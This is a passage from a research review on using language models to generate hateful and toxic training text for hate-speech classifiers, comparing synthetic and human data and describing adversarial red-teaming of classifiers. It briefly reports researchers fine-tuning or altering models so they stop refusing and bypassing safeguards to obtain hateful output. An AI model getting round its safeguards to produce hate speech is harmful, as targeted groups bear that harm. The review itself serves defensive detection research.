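Errors like these can do more damage than random ones because nearly all of them point the same way, typically marking a mild remark about a minority as toxic. A classifier that learns from enough of them may start to flag harmless mentions of the group, the fault that ToxiGen's balanced design should correct. The benign half of the data counters this effect, and the AUC gains suggest that the noise did not ruin the training, but AUC doesn't measure whether the classifier flagged too many harmless posts.

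The annotators probably made some of the errors. All three agreed on only 55% of the statements in the test set. Annotators also marked a message thanking "MGTOW" as harmless, probably because they didn't recognise the name of a misogynist movement. As a partial remedy, Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-labelled statements, ran it over the full dataset and published its predictions next to the prompt labels.

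### GPT-4 and the seed posts

ToxiGen depended on GPT-3 producing toxic text when prompted. Developers have since trained their chatbots to refuse requests for such text, so ToxiGen's success doesn't show whether an ordinary model is still enough.

*ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate harmful posts from 50 to 200 human-written ones. GPT-4 lists what makes each post harmful, then writes new ones that vary in tone, irony, country and year, sometimes with text before or after to give context. It also grades its own output, and the system restyles the best tenth and adds them to the seed posts for the next round. The table shows the macro-F1 of classifiers trained on the resulting posts, with BERT's score first and RoBERTa's second. The four datasets are AHSD (offensive tweets), HTPO (tweets about the 2020 US election), HASOC (hate and offensive posts) and CMS (sexism).

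| Dataset | All human examples | Simple prompting, 200 seeds | ToxiCraft, 50 seeds | ToxiCraft, 200 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHSD | 86.0 / 88.0 | 63.2 / 68.0 | 62.4 / 63.7 | 89.0 / 88.4 |
| HTPO | 74.0 / 69.0 | 59.2 / 58.7 | 40.6 / 38.9 | 70.3 / 70.5 |
| HASOC | 58.2 / 57.3 | 32.6 / 31.1 | 15.2 / 16.0 | 58.9 / 56.1 |
| CMS | 85.2 / 85.4 | 63.8 / 66.2 | 53.2 / 55.9 | 86.3 / 86.5 |

With 200 seeds, ToxiCraft beat the full human training set in six of eight comparisons, usually by about a point. The human sets were small, which weakens this result as evidence for using an ordinary model. Going by the published dataset sizes, three of them had about 840 harmful posts each for training, while ToxiCraft had 200 seeds and up to 1,000 synthetic posts. HTPO had only about 246 harmful posts, so the 200 seeds already amounted to about four fifths of that number.

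Some of the scores are also hard to believe. A classifier that labeled every HASOC post harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 44, yet ToxiCraft with 50 seeds scores 15. In a cross-dataset test, BERT trained with synthetic text based on AHSD scored 67.3 on HASOC, 9 points more than when trained with HASOC's own human labels. Hui and colleagues took some baseline figures from another team's paper and acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been trained on the AHSD tweets.

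In 2024, GPT-4 produced a usable text in 52% to 79% of attempts, with the lowest rate for political hate. Three less capable open models did so in only 22% to 32% of attempts on AHSD.

An outside test of ToxiCraft's prompts was much less favourable. In their ToxiGAN experiments, Li and colleagues used the prompts with three ordinary models and compared the output with real posts. The table shows the change in F1 for the hateful classes, averaged over four datasets, when each source supplied the second half of the training set.

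| Source of the second half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | +1.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o's results varied widely by dataset. Its text helped more than the real posts did on the Twitter data, but on HateXplain, which sorts hate by target, it lowered BERT's F1 by 5 points. Li and colleagues' explanation is that safety training makes the output milder, but they didn't test this, since they measured toxicity only for ToxiGAN and an older adversarial generator. The task could also be responsible, because these datasets have three to seven categories, some as specific as irony and slander, while Hui and colleagues used only two, harmful and harmless.

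### Cleaner labels in Portuguese

*ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial chatbot, to produce 53,274 Portuguese sentences from only 160 human-written examples. The examples were about Black people and women, but the dataset covers nine groups, including Indigenous Brazilians, immigrants and elderly people. GPT-3 had only extended a list of examples, whereas GPT-4o mini received instructions to write a particular kind of discourse, such as playing down a group's problems or acknowledging them. It then rewrote the results in both toxic and non-toxic versions, so that hostile vocabulary sometimes appears in harmless sentences.

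Three native speakers labelled 5,208 of the sentences without seeing the machine's labels. They disagreed with the machine on about 6% of the toxicity labels and under 1% of the target groups. In ToxiGen's larger sample, the toxicity figure is about 23% across both kinds of prompt. The two figures come from different annotators using different guidelines, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model trained to follow instructions gives more reliable labels. The sentences may also be more obvious, which would make them easier to label and less useful as training data.

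Brito and colleagues trained one classifier on ToxSyn-PT and three on Portuguese social media datasets, then tested each classifier on all the other datasets. The table shows recall for toxic text. The ToxiGen test set is a machine translation of human-labelled statements.

| Test set | Trained on ToxSyn-PT | Trained on ToLD-BR (Twitter) | Trained on OLID-BR (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxSyn-PT | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
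| ToxiGen, translated | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| ToLD-BR | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| OLID-BR | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The classifier trained on ToxSyn-PT missed 83% of the toxic tweets in ToLD-BR, and the one trained on ToLD-BR found only 10 of 2,472 toxic sentences in ToxSyn-PT. The researchers conclude that everyday online insults and prejudice against minorities are different problems. That is plausible, because few posts in ToLD-BR attack a protected group. But machine authorship could explain part of the result equally well, since GPT models wrote both datasets on which the ToxSyn-PT classifier did well.

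A better test of the two explanations uses human-written posts that attack the same groups. Brito and colleagues collected 2,318 such posts from existing datasets and trained a separate classifier for each group. Average macro-recall (recall averaged over the two classes) was 0.64 on these posts and 0.70 on translated ToxiGen. Guessing would give 0.5. So what the classifiers learned from the synthetic data transfers to human hate speech about the same groups, but weakly.

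### Fine-tuning a model that refuses

If ordinary models refuse or soften their output, a developer can train one to comply. *ToxiLab* (2024), from the same team as ToxiCraft, tested this using proprietary human-labelled data. It first prompted open models without extra training. For hate, Gemma refused altogether, two LLaMA models produced valid examples at most 10% of the time, and Mistral and Vicuna did so at least 85% of the time. Both LLaMA models did much better with political content.

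The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on 6,000 texts, half of them harmful, which turned it into a generator built to produce toxic text. They judged each generator by the F1 score of a small neural network trained on its output.

| Generator | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted only | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 0.628 | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.583 |
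| Mistral, fine-tuned on hate, violence and sexual content | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.713 | 0.541 |
| The same, with GPT-written examples added | 0.667 | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.788 |

(The paper also gives 0.628 for GPT-4 on sexual content, apparently copied from the hate column.)

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a purpose-built generator and the same model without the extra training. The purpose-built one did better, though not in every case. The gain was large for sexual content, moderate for hate and tiny for violence. Fine-tuning on hate alone gave scores between 0.540 and 0.590, worse than no fine-tuning. For self-harm, which the fine-tuning data did not cover, the score fell until the researchers added examples written by GPT, an ordinary model.

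The fine-tuned model also has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with its willingness to write hate. It learned from thousands of human-labelled texts, while the prompted models were given a handful of examples. A classifier could learn from those texts directly, but the main results don't include one that did. Fine-tuning also didn't remove every trace of the earlier training, and one attempt at abuse read, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

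### Which models still comply

*PersonaHate*, published in November 2026, is the newest and largest test of ordinary models. It gave eight such models the same 155,380 prompts. Each prompt described an invented speaker and asked for that person's views of one of 34 groups. Half the prompts asked for positive views and half for negative ones, all in a context that made refusals less common. Six automatic judges then labelled the output, and a text counted as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful. The last column below is each model's number of usable texts multiplied by its hate rate.

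| Model | Prompts answered | Hateful share of answers | Hateful texts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 28,800 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 21,300 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 18,500 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 18,200 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 16,900 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1,200 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 800 |

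The three commercial models supplied only about 5% of the hateful texts, and open models supplied the rest. GPT-4o mini answered most of the prompts, but the judges rarely considered its answers hateful, which fits the suspicion that chatbots tone down harmful content when they don't refuse to write it. The whole run cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours on a graphics processor. A developer who could choose any model therefore had plenty of ordinary ones that would write hate, although none of the eight is close to the current frontier.

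Refusal also depends heavily on the request. Gemma refused to write any hate for *ToxiLab*, while a later version answered nine in ten of the prompts here. The LLaMA models show a similar contrast.

The project still relied on human hate speech. More than half of its speakers came from descriptions that GPT-4o inferred from real 4chan posts. With GPT-4o mini, these descriptions led to hateful output about three times as often as general-purpose ones did.

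When the researchers trained four existing classifiers further on the data, each one's average F1 across four benchmarks rose. But one of those benchmarks is machine-written, and the results look different when it is separated from the other three.

| Classifier | Human-written, before | Human-written, after | Machine-written, before | Machine-written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 69.6 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 86.8 |
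| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 69.1 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 73.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 87.1 |

On human-written text, the two weaker classifiers improved slightly and the two stronger ones did not, much as with the fine-tuned generators of Pendzel and colleagues. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on *PersonaHate* averaged 70.4 on the human-written benchmarks. That is respectable for a classifier trained without human-written hate speech, but below the 73.8 of LFTW-RoBERTa, which was trained on text that people wrote to fool a classifier.

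Prompted data seems more valuable when hate takes a new form and no human dataset exists yet. The researchers generated 540 labelled texts on recent topics, including mask-wearing and the Capitol riot, and used them to adapt three classifiers. F1 on a benchmark of such topics rose from 63.2 to 69.9 for LFTW-RoBERTa and from 61.0 to 76.7 for a classifier based on Llama 3.1. Prompting an ordinary model also suits these cases because it is faster than training a new generator, which would first require collecting posts.

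Using judges largely avoids the labelling problem in ToxiGen. In a check of 400 texts, the majority of human annotators agreed with the judges on 87%. But the judges are chatbots and moderation tools. If three of the six miss a veiled insult, the dataset records it as harmless, and a classifier trained on it learns to let the insult through. ALICE was designed to find such sentences. Developers who want a classifier to catch hate that current tools miss will probably still need people to label it, whichever model writes it.

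## When machine-written text replaces human-written text

If a classifier trains on both human posts and generated text, the human posts can make up for many flaws in the generated text. Training on generated text alone is a harder test of that text. It matters in practice because some developers have no labelled posts in their language, and others have posts that privacy rules stop them from sharing.

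Classifiers trained on human-written text usually outperform those trained on machine-written text when the test posts come from the same source as the human training posts. But the size of the gap varies enormously, and the results poorly fit the popular explanation that machines use too few different insults.

### Six datasets rebuilt with GPT-3

In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) rebuilt six datasets with GPT-3 Curie, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3. They followed the method Wullach and colleagues used with GPT-2, using a separate generator for each class and filtering the output with a classifier. Each generator wrote at least 40,000 texts.

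Four of the datasets contain English hate speech. GermEval contains toxic German comments, and PCL contains English text that is patronising or condescending. The table shows the macro-F1 of classifiers trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts and tested on original posts.

| Dataset | Toxic texts left after filtering | Trained on original text | Trained on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
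| Founta | 13% | 85.1 | 83.1 |
| HatEval | 55% | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| GermEval | 13% | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| PCL | 23% | 81.5 | 73.4 |
| Davidson | 4% | 92.6 | 75.7 |
| Stormfront | 57% | 84.4 | 40.3 |

Synthetic text roughly matched the original on the first three datasets and did significantly worse on the other three. The results on the first three are less trustworthy. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz report that some Founta and GermEval posts appeared in both the training and test data, and that they accidentally included Spanish posts when fine-tuning the HatEval generators. They also seem to have scored the classifiers on posts that the generators had been trained on, which would favour the synthetic text.

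The researchers repeated the comparison with the classes left unbalanced, which made 12 tests. Synthetic text did significantly worse in four, but the other eight don't show that it was as good, because each test had only five rounds and scores varied widely between them. On the unbalanced Stormfront data, for example, synthetic text scored 20 points lower, and even that gap was not significant.

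Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that a harm filter in GPT-3 kept it from writing useful hate speech. Their filtering figures don't fit this explanation well. They discarded 87% of the toxic texts for Founta, where the synthetic data did well, but only 43% for Stormfront, where it failed. They also discarded 77% of the patronising texts, which a harm filter would be unlikely to block.

### Paraphrasing every post

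Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, stayed much closer to the human data. They had three ordinary open models paraphrase each of 30,132 training posts from Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a dataset of comments from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. Each paraphrase kept the label of its source post. They then trained RoBERTa on the human posts or on the paraphrases alone.

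They used three tests. The first was a held-out part of MHS. The second, MDA, consists of tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, labelled for offensive content. The third was HateCheck, the suite of short cases that target known weaknesses. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training text | Labelled hateful | MHS | MDA | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
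| Human posts | 26% | 81.1 | 50.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama 2 paraphrases | 26% | 76.9 | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| Mistral paraphrases | 26% | 77.2 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 26% | 75.4 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 3% | 80.2 | 52.5 | 36.4 |

Classifiers trained on the paraphrases scored four to six points lower on posts from the same dataset, and 17 to 28 points higher on other datasets, than classifiers trained on the original posts. Casula and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing models made the wording more varied, and that classifiers trained on paraphrases rely less on the keywords used to collect the original posts.

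The paraphrases may have raised scores simply by teaching the classifier to flag more text. Two annotators read 3,000 of them and found that almost half no longer fit their source's label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. Training on harmless text still labeled hateful could make a classifier flag fairly mild remarks. This would help on MDA, where text only has to be offensive to count, and on HateCheck, where about two thirds of the cases are hateful. Flagging every HateCheck case would give a macro-F1 of about 41, slightly more than the classifier trained on human posts achieved.

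The last row of the table is consistent with this. When the researchers removed paraphrases that another classifier flagged as mislabelled, the gains outside MHS almost disappeared. But the filter also removed most of the hateful class, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of fewer hateful examples. A test on random posts would show how many false alarms the unfiltered paraphrases cause.

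### What the models leave out

The same annotators looked for reasons machine text differs from human text. Refusals were the most visible reason, though not the most common. Llama 2 refused or merely described the post in 14% of cases, Mistral in 11% and Mixtral in 5%.

Softened wording affected far more of the text. In the human posts, the words most strongly associated with hate were largely slurs and swear words. In the paraphrases, words such as "individuals", "woman" and "homosexual" replaced all the slurs at the top of the list. One model turned a crude complaint about "queer feminist" nonsense into a request to "kindly halt this conduct". A classifier trained on this text may learn to treat ordinary names for groups as signs of hate.

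Kath and colleagues describe a similar problem in work that used language models to explain why a post was toxic. The models often left out the harmful expressions, which were the part the classifier needed.

Safety training probably explains some of the softening, but Mistral and Mixtral, which had no official moderation mechanism, also softened their paraphrases. The request to paraphrase may also contribute, since it may lead a model to write more formally.

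The paraphrases also changed who the hate was about. More than a third of the examples lost their reference to the original group, with the largest losses for gender, race and sexuality. Over half of the posts that mentioned several kinds of identity, such as race and gender together, kept one or none. Where a target remained, the wording was often stereotyped. The words most associated with hate included "promiscuous" for posts about gender, "effeminate" for sexuality and "foolish" for disability.

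Context is harder to reproduce because a post's meaning often depends on things outside its text. Models turned some sarcastic posts defending a minority into sentences that sounded like sincere attacks. Kath and colleagues cite research in which people heard "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" as neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. A generator that writes isolated posts can't supply the conversation, the relationship between the speakers or the forum's norms.

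Annotators could usually recognise machine-written text. They correctly labelled 88% of 500 texts as human or machine writing, although answering "machine" every time would have scored 75%. Newer methods may produce more convincing text. In *PersonaHate*, where models wrote in the voices of invented speakers, annotators mistook 59% of the machine-written samples for human writing.

### Testing the vocabulary explanation

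Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, argue that the main problem is a narrow vocabulary of insults. Their evidence is indirect because their models performed detoxification (rewriting a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning), not classification.

Training a rewriting model requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In the baseline data, ParaDetox, people wrote both sentences in each pair. For the synthetic sets, the researchers altered five open models so that they would not refuse, then had them write toxic versions of either the neutral sentences in ParaDetox or negative film reviews from the SST-2 collection. The researchers then trained a rewriting model on each set and tested it on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox.

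They scored the rewrites on whether they were non-toxic, kept the meaning and read fluently, then combined the three into a joint score. The model trained on human text scored 0.481, and the ten trained on synthetic text scored between 0.322 and 0.459. The synthetic rows below are averages over the five generators.

| Training data | Distinct insults | Non-toxic | Meaning kept | Fluency | Joint score |
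|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 390 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
| Synthetic, from ParaDetox sentences | 326 | 0.840 | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.445 |
| Synthetic, from film reviews | 360 | 0.849 | 0.509 | 0.789 | 0.341 |

The number of distinct insults did not decide the result. By that measure, the film-review sets should have beaten the synthetic ParaDetox sets, but they did much worse. One film-review set contained 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, and led to a joint score of 0.338. The set with the fewest distinct insults, 293, came from ParaDetox sentences and led to a score of 0.451.

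Models trained on the film-review sets removed toxicity about as well as those trained on the synthetic ParaDetox sets, but they changed the meaning more. The joint score is close to the product of the other three, so the contribution of each can be estimated. Lost meaning accounts for about three fifths of the gap between the film-review sets and the human data, and lost fluency for another quarter. Pletenev and colleagues note that adding abuse to an already negative sentence often distorts its meaning. Film reviews are also less like the test sentences than ParaDetox is.

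Vocabulary may still explain some of the smaller gap between human text and the synthetic ParaDetox sets, since most of that gap comes from toxicity the models failed to remove. A count of distinct insults also doesn't measure how often each one appears. One generator used the same swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

These models had been altered to write abuse on request, but their text was still an inferior substitute for human writing. Refusals may still affect the quality of synthetic data, but removing them was not enough in this case to make it as good as human-written text.

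*PersonaHate* tests variety more directly, because it trained classifiers and kept the amount of text fixed. It used DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. The table shows DeBERTa's average F1 on the three human-written benchmarks.

| Training texts | Generators | Groups covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 65.9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 67.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 67.3 |
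| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 70.1 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 72.3 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 73.7 |

Using eight generators instead of one improved results by five to eight points with the same amount of text. With eight generators, 2,000 texts about a single group were nearly as useful as 10,000 texts about five groups from one model. Variety therefore matters, but a developer can get much of it by using several ordinary models and covering more groups. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from differences in vocabulary, style or the content each model would produce.

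DeBERTa trained on the full set performed as well as LFTW-RoBERTa, which was trained on human-written text. But DeBERTa is the stronger base model, so this result does not show that machine-written text is as good for training as human-written text.

### Ukrainian and other languages

The case for replacing human data is strongest in languages that have little of it. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) describes generating Hindi and Vietnamese examples from a handful of English ones, with the targets of the hate changed to suit. Classifiers trained on the generated examples did about as well as those trained only on the available posts in the target language, and sometimes better. Matching those classifiers is a modest result, because the available posts were scarce.

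*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared synthetic and human-labelled training data at different dataset sizes across several languages and classification tasks. Up to about 100 examples, the two worked equally well. Beyond that, human data kept improving the classifier while the benefit of synthetic data levelled off. Results with human data also varied less between runs.

*Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting toxicity training data for Ukrainian, which had none. The researchers machine-translated English comments, sorted Ukrainian tweets with a list of toxic keywords, and paid crowd workers to label tweets. No language model wrote new toxic text, so the comparison is about cheap substitutes for human labelling in general. The researchers trained the same multilingual model on each dataset and tested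 each trained version on all three. The table shows F1 on a scale of 100.

| Training data | Size | Translated test | Keyword test | Crowdsourced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated comments | 24,616 | 70 | 77 | 67 |
| Keyword-sorted tweets | 12,606 | 53 | 99 | 48 |
| Crowdsourced labels | 3,000 | 62 | 93 | 99 |

The smallest dataset gave the best results on tweets. The classifier trained on crowdsourced labels also did well on the keyword test. The classifier trained on keyword-sorted data was almost perfect on its own test but close to useless on tweets that people had labelled, probably because it had learned little more than the keyword list. The harmless half of the keyword data also included news and fiction, so the classifier could separate some of the classes by style.

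On translated comments, however, training on the crowdsourced data led to a score of 62, below the 70 that Mistral achieved with only a prompt. Dementieva and colleagues think that some English comments lost their toxicity in translation. The definitions of toxicity may also differ, since the study counted a text as toxic only if it contained vulgar or profane language, whereas the English labels covered more kinds of abuse. The narrow definition also makes the near-perfect scores less impressive, and they would probably not carry over to implicit hate.

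Toloka's *Toxicity detection* (2025) summarizes the study and concludes that human-labelled data gave near-perfect results inside and outside its own domain. This matches the keyword test result but omits the drop to 62 on translated comments. The crowd workers labelled the tweets on Toloka's platform, and the post ends by offering the company's services.

### Existing detectors on machine-written hate

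So far, the text that classifiers had to catch was written by people. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested eight widely used hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts written by six language models. The texts covered 34 groups, and specialists labelled them by hand. Only 340 of the 3,641 hateful texts came from models with their safeguards in place. The researchers bypassed the safeguards to get the rest. For comparison, they used human-written posts from MHS. The table shows the detectors' macro-F1 on text from two of the six models and on the human posts.

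| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 87.8 | 62.1 | 67.9 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 90.5 | 65.8 | 63.2 |
| Detoxify, original | 78.2 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 70.0 | 58.4 | 54.3 |
| LFTW | 84.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| TweetHate | 84.0 | 82.4 | 74.2 |
| HSBERT | 81.3 | 60.6 | 54.8 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 77.3 | 61.3 | 55.8 |

Across all six language models, detectors scored higher on machine text than on human posts in 46 of 48 combinations. Factors other than authorship may have contributed to this difference. The models answered a few simple prompts, half of them negative, so the hate speech they produced may have been unusually explicit. The two sets of text also had different annotators and labelling schemes.

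Most detectors scored much lower on GPT-4 text than on GPT-3.5 text, though in seven of eight cases they still scored higher than on human posts. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to swearing. GPT-3.5 used profanity in 17% of its harmless texts, while GPT-4 did so in 53%, sometimes to praise a group. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. More examples of hate would do little to fix this, because the detectors needed harmless text with swear words, which a developer can get without a harmful generator.

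Performance also changed differently for different groups, which an average would not show. On human posts, Perspective scored 80.4 for text about gay people and 75.7 for text about straight people. On machine text the order reversed, with 66.7 for gay people and 83.4 for straight people. A detector that treats groups fairly on human posts may therefore not treat them fairly on machine text.

### Matching the training text to its target

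For a platform where people write the posts, the best training text is a sample of that platform's own posts. If the shortage is of labels and not of posts, a model can supply the labels. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, compared these options for cyberbullying:

| Training messages | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Human | 81.5% |
| Real | Machine | 79.1% |
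| Machine-written, best result | Machine | 75.8% |
| Machine-written by GPT-4o | Machine | about 70% |

Replacing the human labels lowered the score by 2.4 points, and replacing the messages as well lowered it by at least another 3.3. The GPT-4o result is worse than it looks, because a classifier that labeled every message harmless would have scored 69.7%.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) supports the same approach for moving a hate speech classifier to a new dataset. Training on a large language model's labels for the new posts substantially improved the classifier without any human labels from that dataset. When the classifier trained on its own predictions instead, its average AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647, so the labels have to come from a model that has information the classifier lacks. Combining machine labels with human labels for randomly chosen posts also worked better than using the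 human labels alone.

Machine labels still need checking. Kath and colleagues cite evidence that some families of models regularly miss abuse while others label too much text as abusive, and that each family errs in the same direction across datasets. A few hundred human labels would be enough to reveal a large bias like this.

Generated text is a reasonable start where no suitable posts exist, such as for a new language or a group that the data barely mentions. The gains level off early in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, which suggests that the developer should soon begin collecting real examples, and prioritise those over generating tens of thousands more.

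Machine-written training text is most useful when the text a classifier must catch is also machine-written, as with automated accounts or a chatbot's replies. On the machine-written HateBench texts, a RoBERTa classifier trained only on *PersonaHate* scored an F1 of 87.1, higher than all three RoBERTa classifiers trained on human-written data, but two of those three did better than it on human posts. The HateBench comparison also favours *PersonaHate* because both datasets cover the same 34 groups.

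Such training text also becomes outdated. Most of the detectors that worked well on text from GPT-3.5 did poorly on text from GPT-4, and examples from one year's models may lack patterns that appear in the next year's. An operator whose users include both people and bots will need recent examples from both groups, with a separate test score for each, because a detector can have a good average score while working mainly on the easier machine text.

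## Human and automated red-teaming as sources of training data

Apart from ALICE and a few adversarial systems, the generators described so far produced text without any information about the classifier it would train, so the classifier probably already handled much of it well. Red-teaming instead looks for the classifier's mistakes. In the human version, people keep writing text until the current classifier gets it wrong. The developer checks the labels, adds the errors to the training data and retrains the classifier, and then people try to fool the new version.

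If human red-teaming works well enough, defenders can get difficult harmful examples without any generator. In automated red-teaming, a language model writes the examples, but it need not be a harmful model.

### Three rounds of breaking and fixing

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, began with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 Wikipedia comments. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger online. Workers saw the classifier's label after each attempt and could try again. After collecting 1,000 messages, the team retrained the classifier, and in later rounds a message had to be marked safe by both the original and the newest version. The three rounds produced 3,000 messages.

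As a control, workers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to fool, and the team trained the same kind of classifier on those. In both cases, the team added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one. The table shows F1 for the offensive class.

| Test messages | Original classifier | 3,000 standard | 1,000 adversarial | 2,000 adversarial | 3,000 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
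| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, since each round kept only messages those versions had missed. Standard messages barely prepared the classifier for the later rounds, though people wrote those too. About 18% of the standard messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

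The classifier also became harder to fool. Workers trying to fool it scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. But when they could reply to an existing conversation, their average rose to 2.89. For example, one worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. So the loop fixes the weaknesses people can find under its rules, and changing the rules can expose others.

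The improvement came with more false alarms on ordinary text. On the Wikipedia comments, three adversarial rounds raised recall from 82% to 86% but lowered precision from 85% to 71%. Those figures imply about two and a half times as many false alarms as the original classifier raised, and nearly twice as many as the classifier trained on standard messages. This may be because the workers were asked only for offensive messages that looked safe, so nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive.

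### DynaHate

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked 20 trained annotators to write hateful text that a classifier would miss and non-hateful text that it would wrongly flag. Over four months, the annotators wrote the 41,255 entries in the DynaHate dataset, 54% of them hateful. The team had trained the first classifier, a RoBERTa model, on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets.

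The instructions changed from round to round. In the first round, annotators relied on their own ideas. From the second round on, half of the entries were contrast pairs, which annotators made by changing an existing entry just enough to reverse its label. They might replace "black people" with "the local council", or turn an attack into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". In the last two rounds, annotators also looked at real hate sites for inspiration, and in the fourth each had a particular group to write about.

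The table shows how often each round's entries fooled the classifier used in that round, and each classifier's macro-F1 on the test data from all four rounds.

| Classifier's training data | Share of entries that fooled it | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 54.7% | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
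| Plus round 2 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus round 3 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on round 1 data made the classifier much better at round 1 entries but no better at round 4 entries. Adding round 2 data raised the round 4 score by 14 points, and round 3 data added only one more point. The annotators were becoming more skilled, so a steady error rate in the last two rounds does not mean that the classifier had stopped improving.

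A classifier trained on the second round alone, about 8,000 entries, scored between 75 and 77 on the last three test sets. That was within two points of the final classifier and far above the one trained on nearly half a million existing posts. The comparison favours the small dataset, because all the test entries came from the same project and followed the same guidelines. The contrast pairs may explain much of the result, but the second round also introduced a list of known weaknesses to target, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

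Subtle hate was among the hardest kinds to detect. In the rounds where annotators recorded the type of hate, 46% of entries expressing veiled hostility fooled the classifier, compared with 18% of threats. Praise or support for hateful people, groups and events had the highest rate, at 55%, but the dataset has only 207 such entries.

The finished classifier, the LFTW model, did better on human-written benchmarks than a classifier trained only on *PersonaHate*'s machine-written text. Both are RoBERTa classifiers, so the comparison is fairly good, but the LFTW model was also trained on the 11 older datasets.

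### Testing with HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, which several of the generator experiments used. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where a tester checks one ability at a time. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then chose 29 abilities to test. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as threats or slurs with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it.

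Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with each of seven groups. Five annotators checked every case, and the team discarded any that fewer than four of them labeled as intended, along with others from the same template. The table gives the accuracy of two commercial classifiers in 2020, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
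|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% |
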